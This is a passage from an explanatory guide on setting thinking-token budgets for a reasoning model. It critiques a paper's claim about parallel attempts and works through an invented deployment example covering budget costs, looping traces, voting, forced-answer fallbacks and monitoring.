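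The paper concludes that the method solves problems that more parallel attempts can't. This goes a little too far, because 256 failures don't prove that more attempts would also fail. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, all 256 will fail 46% of the time, and a fresh batch of 256 would succeed at least once 54% of the time. A fair comparison would need a second batch of ordinary attempts on the same problems.

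### Setting limits for one deployment

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a team might choose its settings. The team runs a service that performs engineering calculations. It tests the model on 600 of its own questions at five thinking budgets, forcing an answer whenever a trace reaches the budget. A correct answer saves 20 cents of staff time, and a million tokens cost $5. The last two columns give the value and cost of each doubling of the budget, per 1,000 requests.

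| Thinking budget | Correct | Unfinished traces | Mean thinking tokens | Added value | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 71% | 38% | 2,900 | | |
| 8,000 | 80% | 17% | 3,900 | $18.00 | $5.00 |
| 16,000 | 84% | 6% | 4,700 | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| 32,000 | 85% | 2% | 5,200 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 64,000 | 85% | 1.5% | 5,800 | $0.00 | $3.00 |

Raising the thinking budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens is worth twice what it costs. Doubling it again to 32,000 costs slightly more than it is worth, and the results don't justify 64,000 either, so the team sets the default at 16,000.

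Before rejecting the 32,000-token budget, the team looks at the traces still running at 16,000 tokens, which would number 60 in 1,000 requests. A loop test flags 15 of them, none of which ever finishes. Letting those 15 run to 32,000 would waste 240,000 tokens, almost half of the 500,000 that the longer budget adds. Without them, the extension costs $1.30 and still brings in $2.00. The team therefore closes looping traces at 16,000 and lets the other 45 continue up to 32,000.

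The extra accuracy is uncertain. Between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, eight of the 600 answers went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The net gain is six questions, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to twelve. The team treats the extension as provisional and plans to recheck it with more questions.

By the same arithmetic, voting is not worth its cost for ordinary requests. Two additional runs at the default budget would use 9,400 more tokens per request, or $47 per 1,000 requests, and would save only $32 even if voting corrected every remaining mistake. For a small class of requests where an error costs $50, the savings from three runs could easily exceed their cost. The team would first test whether voting helps on those requests.

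The team must also decide what to do with traces that still have no answer. Of the 45 that continue, five are unfinished at 32,000 tokens, bringing the total to 20 failures per 1,000 requests, including the loops. The software closes these traces and asks for an answer, with a limit of 2,000 tokens in case the model keeps thinking. In the team's tests, only a quarter of such forced answers were right, so the service marks them as unfinished and passes them to an engineer. If the model could take actions, such as ordering parts, the fallback should be to take none.

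Once the service is running, the team logs thinking and answer lengths for each kind of request. It watches the share of traces that reach 16,000 tokens, because the mean would hardly change if a few more traces began to loop. At 5,000 requests a day, it expects about 300 traces to reach that length. The daily count has a standard error of about 17 from chance alone, so more than 350 in a day is worth investigating. The team also watches for a rise in very short traces, since attackers can sometimes make a model think less.

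A longer tail of thinking lengths may just mean that customers are asking harder questions. To find out, the team reruns a fixed set of test questions. If the traces for those questions have also become longer, the cause is more likely to be a change in the model, the prompt or the serving software.

The team repeats the whole sweep after every model update. Suppose a new version scores 86% at 8,000 tokens and stays at 86% up to 64,000. A test at only the old default would show a gain of two points, but it would not show that larger budgets no longer raise the score. The team could halve the default and drop the extension. It would then rerun its safety tests at the new settings, because the earlier tests used longer budgets.
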